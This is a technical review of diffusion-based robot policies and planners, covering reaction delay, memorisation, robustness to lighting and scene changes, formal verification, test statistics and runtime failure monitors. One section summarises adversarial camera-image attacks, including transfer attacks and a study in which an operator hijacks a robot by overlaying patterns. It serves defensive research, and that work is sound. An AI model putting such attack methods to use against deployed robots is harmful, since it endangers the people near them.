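### What an action chunk costs in reaction time

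While a robot executes a chunk, new images have no effect on its motion. Let $n$ be the number of actions it executes, $f$ the number of actions per second and $d$ the computing time. If the robot stands still while it computes, the longest delay between an event and the first response is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{n}{f} + 2d$$

The computing time counts twice because the event may happen just after the camera takes a picture. The robot then computes and executes a chunk based on the old picture, takes a new picture, and computes again.

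Cowling executed 24 actions per chunk with Diffusion Policy, which takes 0.8 seconds at the recordings' 30 frames per second. With a computing time of 0.1 seconds, the longest delay is 1 second, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre. Executing 8 actions would cut the longest delay to 0.47 seconds. ACT executed all 100 of its actions, so its longest delay is 3.5 seconds.

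Slow computation can delay a robot's response more than executing a chunk of actions does. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* measured about 2.65 seconds of computing per chunk on its robot, which paused each time. If the scene changes just after the robot observes it, the response must wait for two computations, which add up to 5.3 seconds to the delay. A robot that keeps moving while it computes, as π0.7 does, adds only one computation to the delay. If it executes 25 actions per chunk at 50 per second, and computing takes 240 milliseconds, the longest delay simulated in its training, it would respond within 0.74 seconds.

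In exchange, the robot moves more smoothly and makes fewer decisions. An average demonstration in Cowling's data has 514 frames. A policy that chose each action separately would make 514 decisions, each based on a state shaped by its earlier errors. With 24 actions per chunk, it makes about 21 decisions, and ACT makes about 5.

Tests with stationary objects don't show the drawback of acting on old images. In Cowling's experiment, the ball stayed still until the arm touched it, and ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 runs after training on 100 demonstrations, despite going more than 3 seconds without using a new image. That result doesn't show how the arm would behave if somebody reached for the ball.

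### Recalling the nearest demonstration

Diffusion policies often work from a few dozen demonstrations, and one explanation is that they generalize from them. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* proposes instead that they memorize the recorded action sequences and replay whichever one belongs to the most similar image. To test this, the researchers recorded 30 demonstrations of a real arm grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They scored each motion of the trained policy by

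$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the nearest recording}}{\text{distance between the two nearest recordings}}$$

An exact replay scores 1, and a motion halfway between two recordings scores 0.5.

The scores stayed close to 1. When the cup was between training positions, the policy replayed the motion for one of the neighbouring positions instead of blending their motions. It also replayed a recorded motion when tape or a hammer lay on the table, and even when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. For such unfamiliar images, it mostly replayed the same one or two motions.

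In five of seven unfamiliar scenes, the policy replayed the correct motion for the cup's position, and in the other two it replayed a wrong one. When the fixed camera's image was a cat, the wrist camera still showed the real scene, which may explain some of the successes. The output resembles a recording whether the motion is right or wrong, so smooth, decisive movement is not evidence that the policy has recognized the scene.

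The researchers then built an actual lookup table, which converts the current images into a short list of numbers, finds the closest stored example and replays its actions. With this table, the robot grasped the cup in all 30 familiar positions, as it did with the diffusion policy, and each decision took about 0.009 seconds. With a cruder table that compared raw pixels, it succeeded in only 63% of the positions, although that table always found the right recording when tested on the recorded scenes. This suggests that much of a policy's ability to cope with small differences comes from how it compares images, not how it generates actions.

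This evidence is narrow because it comes from one cup-grasping task with a single demonstration per position, which gave the policy little chance to learn anything but how to replay demonstrations. In a toy experiment in the same paper, a large diffusion network trained on 20 points of a star-shaped curve reproduced only those points, but the same network learned the whole star when trained on 100,000 points. Models trained on far more robot data may therefore generalize better than this policy did. Planners can also join pieces of recordings into new routes, which a table of whole sequences can't do.

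A second task shows the same rigidity. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a policy that had learned to push a T-shaped block to one fixed goal. When they moved the goal in four directions, the policy succeeded in none of 40 runs. It produced nearly the same actions wherever the goal was.

### Do simpler regression policies do as well?

If a policy mostly recalls actions, a network that predicts one action directly might do just as well. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both because earlier comparisons often gave diffusion policies newer and larger ones. They turned a flow-matching policy into a regression policy by setting its noise input to zero. They did not test diffusion that adds fresh noise at each denoising step.

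Regression fell more than 5% behind flow matching on only a few tasks, all of which needed high precision. On four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, versions of the robot model π0 averaged 90.6% with regression and 92.5% with flow matching. The choice of network often mattered more than the choice of method.

The usual argument for diffusion, that it can represent several ways of doing a task, found little support. Pan and colleagues drew many actions for the same observation and looked for separate groups, choosing situations where several actions were reasonable. They found a single group each time. If half the actions had gone left around the block and half right, averaging them should have ruined performance, yet the average of 64 samples did almost as well as one:

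| Starting noise | Pushing a T-shaped block | Kitchen tasks | Hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| Random | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Average of 64 random samples | 95% | 97% | 76% |

This conflicts with Chi and colleagues' observation that Diffusion Policy used both routes around the block about equally often. The difference may come from the type of model or from its training. Pan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations seldom show two different actions for nearly identical observations, so a network can learn to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. Regression would still fail if the demonstrations showed different, equally good actions for the same observation, as in the example of the post.

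A second pass did help on the precise tasks. Pan and colleagues trained a network to predict the action and also to recover it from a slightly noisy version. In use, the network predicts an action and then refines it once, with no randomness. This two-step policy performed as well as flow matching. Training with noise but without the second pass did no better than regression, and using a second pass without training noise did worse.

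Pan and colleagues disturbed recorded states slightly, as accumulated errors would, and measured how far each policy's action strayed from combinations of the experts' actions in nearby states. The flow-matching and two-step policies stayed closer to those combinations than the regression policy did. Flow matching also reacted less sharply than regression to small disturbances. In one version of the block task, a given disturbance changed the regression policy's action twice as much as the flow policy's. The researchers have no explanation for why iteration keeps a policy's actions closer to the experts'.

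Staying close to expert actions helps when a robot has drifted a centimetre off course, because those actions are still roughly right, but not when the scene has changed so much that they are wrong.

### Changing the scene on real robots

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500 trials with two diffusion policies that picked up objects. They trained both on over 3,000 demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink background, and both succeeded about 65% of the time in those conditions. They then changed one thing at a time: the colour of the lighting or the background, an extra object, a person near the table, or the table's height. Each policy ran at least 20 times under each of twelve changes.

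Extra objects and a nearby person hardly affected the more robust policy, which combined diffusion with a conventional motion planner. New colours moderately reduced its performance. Changing the table's height by what the paper describes as a few centimetres had the largest effect, cutting the policy's success rate to about 10%. A different height changes where objects appear to the overhead camera, and the demonstrations had varied where objects lay on the table but not the table's height.

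A grasping rate that stays the same when somebody stands beside the table counts as robustness, but it measures only whether the robot got the object, so a policy that ignored the person completely would get the same score.

Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 more demonstrations in each of three difficult conditions: the new table height, blue lighting and a blue background. This raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven, and by a factor of two to five under other colours for which they had collected no data.

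Researchers could also estimate beforehand which changes would hurt performance. They used an image editor to add each change to photographs of the normal scene, then measured how unusual the edited photographs were to the policy. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. This method can't predict the effect of changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object.

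Lighting has produced less consistent results. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real arm, including ACT and Diffusion Policy, in normal light and in less than a tenth of it. No policy's number of successes changed by more than one in ten runs. Judging by the title, this was probably because the cameras compensated for most of the change before the images reached the policy. With only ten runs per policy at each light level, the true change in Diffusion Policy's success rate could be anywhere from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 45.

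A camera can compensate for dimness more easily than for a new shadow. In *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a non-diffusion policy trained in one common way did much worse under strong side lighting or a blue highlight, but not in dim light. *RoboLight* (2026) tested Diffusion Policy in 180 runs, varying the colour, direction and intensity of the light. The main problem was locating objects, and coloured light made some objects, such as a green cube, harder to find than others.

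These studies don't show whether diffusion copes with new scenes better or worse than other methods. Cowling's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, running all policies in about half the light of the demonstrations. ACT reached 37 successes in 40, π0.5 stayed near 70% and Diffusion Policy peaked near 50%. But Cowling used a single task and one training recipe per policy, and the light was only one of several possible causes of failure. Retesting the same trained network also changed the result by an average of two successes in ten.

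Engineers can also design a policy to be insensitive to a known kind of change, such as a change in lighting. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the image encoder, the part of the network that summarizes camera images for the denoiser. The encoder makes a ring of copies of each image at different brightness levels, processes them all the same way and keeps the strongest response at each place. A uniformly brighter image produces the same copies in a different order, so the strongest responses, and therefore the distribution of actions, stay the same.

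This holds exactly for brightness steps that match the ring and leave no pixel too bright or too dark to represent. Other lighting changes alter the summary by a limited amount. The policy had the highest success rate of all the methods compared in every test with altered lighting, including one on a real robot arm. In normal light, it matched the ordinary diffusion policy.

### Tampering with the camera images

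An attacker can search for the image changes that do the most harm. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) tested such attacks on diffusion policies released by Chi and colleagues, in six simulated tasks and with full access to the trained networks. Altering each pixel by at most 3% of its range, with a new alteration for every image, cut success from 92% to at most 2% in moving a can and from 86% to zero in hanging a tool. Random noise of similar strength left success at 88% and 82%, respectively. A single alteration, prepared in advance and added to every image, still cut success with the can to 10% or less.

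They also placed a small printed pattern in the simulated scene. For one policy that hung tools, a pattern of random colours reduced success from 86% to 12%, and one designed as an attack reduced it to 2%. An ordinary unfamiliar object on the table might therefore reduce that policy's success nearly as much as an attack.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compares Diffusion Policy with four other imitation methods, again in simulation and with one fixed alteration per attack. Of these, LSTM-GMM outputs a mixture of action distributions, IBC scores many candidate actions and picks the best, and VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of action codes. The table shows success before and after tampering by an attacker with full access to the policy.

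| Policy | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 97% to 7% | 76% to 0% | 50% to 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% to 0% | 90% to 5% | 51% to 0% |
| IBC | 76% to 69% | 2% to 1% | 0% to 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% to 41% | 97% to 1% | 59% to 2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% to 47% | 97% to 0% | 96% to 1% |

Diffusion Policy held up better than plain regression on the easiest task, though its results there varied widely between runs. It failed almost completely on the other two tasks.

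Attackers with less access also succeeded in some cases. Kalra and colleagues prepared alterations on one copy of Diffusion Policy and used them against another, independently trained copy. The second copy still lifted the cube in 97% of runs, but it fitted the nut in only 12% and never moved the can. Alterations prepared on a different kind of policy left Diffusion Policy with 31% to 88% success on the can and at least 87% on the nut. Keeping a network's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can train a similar network.

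Yin and colleagues used an attack to steer the robot, not just make it fail. Their attackers had a full copy of the policy and could overlay a pattern on the live camera images. A person at a keyboard switched between a few prepared patterns to direct the robot to a target that the policy had never learned to reach. This worked in all 40 trials in each of four tasks: pushing a block, flying a simulated delivery drone, and driving a simulated and a real wheeled robot. When the operator removed the pattern, the policy went back to its normal behaviour. All four operators were researchers, and the study did not test a physical pattern in front of the camera.

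### Does random sampling protect the policy?

A diffusion policy starts from fresh noise each time, so an attacker can't know in advance which action it will produce. Kalra and colleagues suggest that this randomness may explain why attacks were less effective against some methods on the easiest task. But LSTM-GMM also represents a spread of possible actions, and it did worse than plain regression on that task.

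Random sampling is a weak defence against tampering because the tampered image enters every denoising step and pushes each one the same way. Suppose tampering shifts every chunk 1 centimetre to the left, while random sampling scatters the chunks by about 2 centimetres. If nothing corrects the robot's course, after 25 chunks the shifts add up to 25 centimetres, while the random movements partly cancel and add up to only about 10 centimetres.

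More denoising doesn't remove the shift either. When Yin and colleagues raised the number of denoising steps from 3 to 20, the shift in the policy's actions grew slightly, from 140 to 152 pixels. The takeover worked with both flow matching and diffusion, with or without fresh noise at each step. This fits with Pan and colleagues' finding that random and zero starting noise give almost the same success, which suggests that the observation largely determines what the robot does.

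Chen and colleagues located the weakness in the image encoder. Their alterations changed its output far more than random noise did, so the denoiser received a misleading description of the scene. A defence probably has to act at or before the encoder, but none of the three attack studies measured one. Kalra and colleagues propose training on tampered images, randomly changing the input, or limiting how strongly the encoder can react. Measurements support the brightness-resistant encoder as a remedy for one natural change, but its exact guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters pixels individually.

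A safety filter can limit the damage without detecting the attack. The braking check in PACS, for example, is the same whether the commands come from an intact policy or a hijacked one. The check works only if the filter locates people with sensors the attacker doesn't control. Even then, the filter would stop the arm from hitting somebody but not from putting a medicine bottle in the wrong tray.

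## What can be proved about a diffusion planner before it is used?

Current tools cannot prove that a diffusion planner of ordinary size produces only safe plans. Researchers have proved properties of simpler systems, such as a basic controller that follows the planner's output, or a tiny planner limited to some of its possible starting noise. Test runs can put an upper limit on how often a planner is likely to fail. But showing that failures are very rare can take hundreds of thousands of runs, and the result holds only while conditions stay as they were in the tests.

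### Bounding every output at once

Neural-network verification checks a whole set of inputs at once, such as every sensor reading within a known error, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Verification calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in the set. If no unsafe output lies within those limits, the network is safe for the whole set.

Suppose a robot slows down when it strays from the centre line of a corridor. Its offset $x$ lies between −10 and 10 centimetres, and a network with two neurons computes the reduction in speed $y$, in centimetres per second:

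$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 10, so the method gives a range of 0 to 20 for $y$. The true maximum is 10, because one of the neurons always outputs zero, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same $x$. If the robot must never slow by more than 15 centimetres per second, the network is safe, but an upper limit of 20 is too high to prove it.

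Splitting the input range solves the problem here. The first neuron outputs zero for offsets from −10 to 0, the second outputs zero for offsets from 0 to 10, and $y$ is at most 10 in both cases. Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each of 12 inputs produces 4,096 cases.

A verifier can also keep track of $x$. Over this range, a straight line lies on or above each neuron's output:

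$$h_1 \le \frac{x + 10}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{10 - x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds the two lines, $x$ cancels, leaving the exact bound $y \le 10$. The CROWN method carries linear bounds like these through every layer of a network, but the resulting bounds are usually looser than in this example. A verifier can find the exact limits by working through the combinations of active and inactive neurons, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

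### How the bounds loosen

Every neuron that could be either active or inactive adds some slack to the bounds, and each layer starts with the slack from the layer before. Verifying a robot's motion adds more slack, because each action changes the next state, so the calculation has to go through the network again for every action.

Verifiers try to find the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for every allowed starting state and disturbance. In practice they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set misses every obstacle, the robot is safe at that time. If it touches an obstacle, the robot may be able to hit it, or the overlap may contain only states the robot can't reach.

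Suppose the robot's steering corrects half of its offset at each step, so an offset of up to 10 centimetres shrinks to at most 5 after one step. Interval arithmetic adds the offset, between −10 and 10, to the correction, between −5 and 5, as if they were unrelated, and so gives a bound of 15 centimetres. After ten steps the bound is almost 6 metres, while the real offset is at most a tenth of a millimetre. Linear bounds that span many steps avoid much of this growth but require more computation.

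In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) found that larger controllers followed their plans more accurately. This shrank the set of states the system could actually reach, but the computed set grew. The researchers also tried to verify a neural ODE planner, a network that outputs a velocity for each state, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its computed set grew without limit, although the simulated motions stayed within a small region. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for such proofs at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters.

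### Conventional RL policies can be too large as well

Verification works best for a single decision by a small conventional policy. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that can drive forward, left or right. Without a model of the robot's motion, a verifier can check that the robot never chooses forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor noise up to a given size. But a policy can pass such checks at every step and still cause an accident later, because small errors add up.

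Proofs about the whole motion are much harder, even for small networks. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate a conventional controller and verified that they avoid unsafe states. Their method works forward to compute the set of states the system can reach at each of most of the steps, then works backward from the unsafe states to find all the states that could lead to them in the remaining steps. If the forward and backward sets don't overlap, and the forward sets contain no unsafe state, the system is safe. The table gives the verification time in seconds, with the range covering three network sizes.

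| System | State variables | Steps | Forward only | From both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 2–3 | 6–9 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 1,158–2,928 | 260–409 |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 10 | 5,823–7,223 | 3,459–4,182 |

For the aircraft, proving that the system also reaches its goal took up to three more hours with the two-ended method. With forward analysis, going from the smallest networks to the largest, which had four times as many neurons, roughly doubled the time for the car but added only 3% for the aircraft. Over this range, the system's dynamics seem to affect analysis time at least as much as network size does.

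Many modern policies are far larger than these. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, and can verify little about transformers or diffusion models. Those tools therefore can't verify much about an RL policy that feeds camera images through a large transformer either. Conventional RL makes verification easier only if the policy is small and takes a short list of state variables as input.

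### What diffusion adds to the difficulty

Size is an obstacle to proving things about any large policy, so replacing a diffusion planner with a conventional policy of the same size would not remove this obstacle.

Denoising requires repeated network passes, and their number depends on the design. A conventional policy runs its network once per action, or 96 times over 96 actions. Diffuser, with 20 denoising steps and a new plan for every action, runs its network 1,920 times. A diffusion policy that uses ten denoising steps and executes eight actions per chunk needs 120 passes. A planner that makes one plan for all 96 actions with 20 denoising steps needs 20.

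Image inputs make any policy that uses a camera harder to verify. A verifier can describe uncertainty about six state variables as a small box, but a colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. It is also unclear which set of images to verify, since no simple box contains every possible picture of a corridor with a bed in it and excludes all other images. Diffuser plans from states, so it doesn't have these problems.

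Random sampling makes the noise an additional input. A conventional policy can usually run without randomness by taking its average or likeliest action, but a diffusion planner needs noise to start from. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite box contains all of it. A plan in Diffuser's large maze has 1,536 numbers, each of which starts as noise. A box that extends three standard deviations from zero for each number contains only 1.6% of noise samples, because at least one number nearly always falls outside. A box of five standard deviations contains 99.9%, but bounds computed over that box have to cover almost every plan the model can make. Fresh noise at each denoising step adds more inputs.

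### Verifying the controller instead of the planner

Nath and colleagues avoid all these obstacles by leaving the planner unverified. Their method, SaGe-MP, samples plans in advance, treats each one as a fixed list of states, and then verifies a small network that steers the robot along the plan. The proof doesn't involve the diffusion model, so the model can be any size and use any input.

At moment $k$, this tracking controller receives the differences between the current state $x_k$ and the next $N$ planned states $p$:

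$$u_k = \pi\big(p_{k+1} - x_k,\ \dots,\ p_{k+N} - x_k\big)$$

The method uses one controller for all plans. In the main quadcopter tests, this controller had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The method builds and uses a library of verified plans as follows.

1. Sample a plan, and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Write the whole tracked motion, usually 100 steps, as one long calculation. Its inputs are the starting state and the disturbance at each step.
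3. Compute linear bounds on the state at every moment. These give a box $\hat R_k$ that contains every state the robot could be in at moment $k$.
4. Store the plan if every box lies within the safe set $S$ and the last one lies within the goal region $G$:

$$\hat R_k \subseteq S \ \text{ for all } k, \qquad \hat R_K \subseteq G$$

5. During operation, let the planner propose a new plan, find the most similar plan in the library and follow that one instead.

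The last step preserves some of the planner's variety. If the planner sometimes passes above an obstacle and sometimes below it, the library can hold a plan for each route. Nath and colleagues prove how many samples are enough when there are no disturbances. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the planner's samples are close enough to the proposed plan, and all of those pass verification. Then after $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ samples, the probability that the library has no close match is at most $\alpha$. For a 95% chance of a match, a route that makes up 10% of the planner's samples needs about 30 samples, and one that makes up 0.1% needs about 3,000. At two minutes per verification, checking 3,000 samples one after another would take about four days.

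The main test simulated a quadcopter with six state variables flying in a vertical plane past a circular obstacle for 5 seconds. Nath and colleagues sampled 126 plans from a diffusion planner for one region of starting positions. When the quadcopter executed the planned commands without correcting its course, 78.5% of the plans were safe, compared with 94.4% when it used the tracking controller. The verified library covered the whole starting region, so the quadcopter could fly safely from anywhere in it. For a flow-matching planner, 68.5% of 108 plans were safe without correction and 81.5% with tracking, and the library again covered the whole region.

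Full coverage means that the library held a verified plan for every start, not that all 126 plans passed verification. Tracking accounts for most of the diffusion planner's improvement over direct execution, while more than half of the flow-matching planner's improvement comes from discarding plans that the controller could not follow safely.

Verification took about two minutes per plan. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables moving in three dimensions, verifying one 5-second flight around a sphere took 2,153 seconds (about 36 minutes).

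The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The equations of motion are known and differentiable. In some tests a second network stood in for the equations, and the proof then applies to that network's version of the vehicle.
- The disturbance at each step stays within a known limit.
- The vehicle starts inside a given box. In the 12-state test, its position could vary by 10 centimetres in each direction, but its speeds and angles had to match the assumed values exactly.
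- The controller knows the true state. An error in the measured position is not covered unless an engineer includes it among the disturbances.
- The safe set is known, including where every obstacle is.

The proof also covers only the calculated moments, which are 0.05 seconds apart for the quadcopters.

The stored boxes can be reused when a new obstacle appears. If somebody leaves a bed in the corridor, a program can discard the plans whose boxes touch the bed, without verifying anything again. In one test with a neural ODE planner, such a check took 0.12 seconds. If the bed blocks every stored plan, the robot has to stop or make new plans.

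### Verifying part of the starting noise

In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) verify the generative model itself. They add no fresh noise during denoising, so the starting noise determines the whole plan. Their method finds regions of noise from which every plan obeys a rule, then lets the model start only from those regions. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always stay clear of the obstacles and eventually reach the goal".

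The search starts from a random noise sample and adjusts it along a gradient until the resulting plan obeys the rule by a good margin. The method then draws a small box around the adjusted sample and uses CROWN to check that every point in the box leads to a plan that obeys the rule. It enlarges the box until the check fails and keeps the largest box that passed. For diffusion models, Giacomarra and colleagues searched for up to five boxes. The table shows how many of the diffusion models' plans obeyed the rule.

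| Starting noise | Maze | Road junction | Scattered obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any noise | 26% | 36% | 9% |
| Chosen by following the gradient | 87% | 100% | 56% |
| From the verified boxes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A conventional path planner generated the training paths. The rule at the junction requires a left turn, which many of those paths do not make, so the model would often break the rule even if it copied them perfectly. In the maze and among the obstacles, none of the training paths broke the rule, so the model introduced the violations there.

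The proof guarantees that, for one fixed starting position, every plan generated from the verified noise obeys the rule at each of its 15 to 17 planned moments. A robot that starts elsewhere, or replans from a new position, needs a new proof. The proof does not cover the motion between planned moments or whether any robot could follow the plan.

To make verification possible, Giacomarra and colleagues shortened the plans and used only six denoising steps. Interval arithmetic gave bounds too loose to use. With CROWN, each check took about two hours, and enlarging a box takes many checks. A check took about two minutes for a generative adversarial network, an older type of model that produces a path in one pass. That model also had a simpler design and fewer noise inputs, so repeated denoising explains only part of the difference in time. The diffusion planner was too hard to verify on a three-dimensional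 drone task.

The verified boxes also contain very little of the noise. A maze plan has 34 numbers, so even a box one standard deviation wide in every direction, placed where the noise is densest, contains about one noise sample in 150 trillion. Plans from so small a region may all be similar, and Giacomarra and colleagues report that their search kept returning to the same regions.

### What test runs can show

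Testing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them, but it can miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated a million flights in which a small tracking controller followed one plan past an obstacle, and seven ended in a collision. The plan came from a neural ODE, but the same calculation applies to any planner. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. At seven failures per million, a tester needs about 430,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because this failure rate is estimated from only seven collisions, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 210,000 to 1.1 million.

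A robot that made 1,000 such runs a day would collide about every five months. Finding the problem in simulation would take especially long with a slow planner. Feng and colleagues measured 1.68 seconds per action for Diffuser, and at that speed one computer would need more than two years to complete 430,000 runs of 100 actions. A conventional policy that runs its network once per action is usually much quicker to test.

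The computed reachable set for the same controller overlapped the obstacle, which Nath and colleagues present as an immediate warning. Loose bounds can produce an overlap even when a controller is safe, but the seven simulated collisions prove that this controller was unsafe.

The same formula gives a rule for tests without any failure. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

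After $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. DiRecT kept a simulated robot arm clear of added obstacles in all 100 runs, but its collision rate could still be as high as one in 33. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs three million runs without a failure.

The runs must be independent, and the conditions must match those the robot will work in. Repeated runs of the same few plans, as in the DDAT trials with a robot dog, provide less evidence about new plans than runs of different plans would. If engineers retrain the network, they must start counting runs again from zero.

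Testers can find failures sooner by searching for them than by running random scenarios, and can expose faults that random runs would miss. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes genetic algorithms that keep the most promising test scenarios, alter and combine them, and run the policy again. But these scenarios are not a random sample, so the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

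### Conformal prediction

The $3/n$ rule counts failures. Conformal prediction uses measurements from past runs to set a threshold that a new run will exceed with at most a chosen probability $\alpha$. Suppose an engineer records the largest distance between the planned and actual position in each of 99 runs. If the next run is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of setting a new record. The largest of the 99 distances is therefore a valid threshold for $\alpha = 0.01$. In general, the engineer sorts $n$ past values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

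$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the threshold is 8 centimetres, plans that stay at least that far from every obstacle should lead to safe motion in 99% of runs. The calculation requires no knowledge of the network or of how the errors are distributed. Rare events still take many runs, since a threshold for one run in a million requires 999,999 past runs.

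The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs, old and new, carries no information. A newly polished floor breaks this assumption, and the engineer's own margin can break it too if it sends the robot along routes missing from the recorded runs. Successive moments of one run depend on each other, so they don't count as separate runs. Nath and colleagues point out that data from feedback control often violates the assumption. Adaptive versions adjust the threshold as conditions change, but they guarantee the error rate only as a long-run average.

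Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all situations. If 5% of runs pass a bed, a robot could exceed the threshold in a fifth of those runs, and in no others, and still meet the 99% target.

### Training a policy to have tighter bounds

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on a network with conformal prediction to study how much a policy's commands change when its camera moves slightly. The policy uses flow matching and controls a simulated arm that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer.

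The policy is designed to be easy to analyse. A large image network stays frozen, and another layer compresses its output to a summary of 32 numbers. A small network takes this summary, the arm's joint readings and the task, and produces a chunk of ten actions. It uses a single flow step and starts from the image summary instead of random noise.

During training, the method draws a box around the 32 numbers and follows it through the small network. It represents the resulting sets as zonotopes:

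$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\}$$

where $c$ is the centre and the columns of $G$ are directions in which the set extends. Different outputs can share the same $\beta_j$, so the calculation retains common causes like the $x$ in the two-neuron example. The training loss combines the usual imitation error with a penalty when the widest range of any action exceeds a target.

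After training, Huang and colleagues moved the camera at random, by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and 1 degree around it. For each of 200 starting arrangements, they recorded the largest change in any commanded movement across 16 stored states. The threshold at the 99% level is the second largest of these 200 values. Its median over three training runs was 0.111 in the policy's command units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary fine-tuning. Training against the worst changes an attack could find gave 0.138, but one of its three policies fell below the required success rate of 85%.

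The guarantee is that for a new arrangement and a new random camera shift, the commands at the checked states change by no more than the threshold with at least 99% probability. This does not rule out collisions, because a policy whose original commands would drive the arm into the drawer can still meet the guarantee. The stored states also came from runs with the camera in its normal place, so the test never ran the changed commands to see where they would move the arm.

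The zonotope bounds alone give no such guarantee. They hold for any image summary inside the box, but in one of the three repetitions the camera shift moved the summary outside the box for 24% of the test arrangements. The bounds were also about 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack found inside the box. Without set-based training, they were typically more than 500 times as wide, even though the network was small and ran only once.

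Tighter bounds can also reduce success, because a policy that reacts less to its inputs is easier to bound. When Huang and colleagues skipped the compression and bounded all 1,024 image features, the ranges became narrow, but the best policy succeeded in only 50% of runs. With the compression and normal camera positions, success was lower with set-based training than with ordinary training on six of ten tasks, in one case 48% instead of 78%, and higher on three. On the drawer task, the threshold in this comparison was slightly larger with set-based training (0.293 versus 0.250).

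## Can failures be detected while the system is running?

Proofs and advance tests miss some failures, so engineers can add a monitor, a program that watches each run and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Published monitors catch most failures on the tasks researchers calibrated them for. They do worse in unfamiliar scenes, and on a robot that rarely fails, most of their alarms would be false.

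### What a monitor can measure

A diffusion model produces different outputs from different starting noise, so a monitor can draw several action chunks from one observation and measure how much they disagree. Variance is a poor measure of this disagreement. Suppose half the samples pass one metre to the left of a post and half pass one metre to the right. Their sideways positions have a variance of 1 square metre, even though both routes are good. If the samples were instead spread evenly between those two routes, many would hit the post, but the variance would be only 0.33 square metres.

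Entropy separates the two cases. With bins 10 centimetres wide, positions split evenly between two bins have an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and positions split evenly among twenty have an entropy of $\ln 20 = 3.0$.

A monitor can also compare successive plans where they overlap in time, or check whether the network's internal features resemble those from successful runs. The sensitivity measure in Fisher-preserving guidance is another sign of unfamiliar input. If the planner outputs states, a program can compare the planned positions with a map.

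However, the robot may not do what the displayed plan shows. A planner that replans at every step discards most of each plan. In Yang and colleagues' maze test, the robot sometimes entered the unsafe region even though all of SafeDiffuser's planned positions lay outside it.

| Signal | Diffusion planner | Diffusion policy | Conventional RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of samples | Yes | Yes | Only the width of a simple distribution |
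| Overlapping predictions | Yes, when it replans early | Yes, when chunks overlap | No, with one action at a time |
| Internal features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planned states | Yes | No | No |
| Value estimate | With reward guidance | In some designs | Usually |
| Ensemble of networks | Possible but slow | Possible but slow | Fairly cheap |

A sudden fall in a value estimate can indicate that a run is failing. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that trained a value function alongside an imitation policy to detect failures this way. But these estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where detecting failure matters most.

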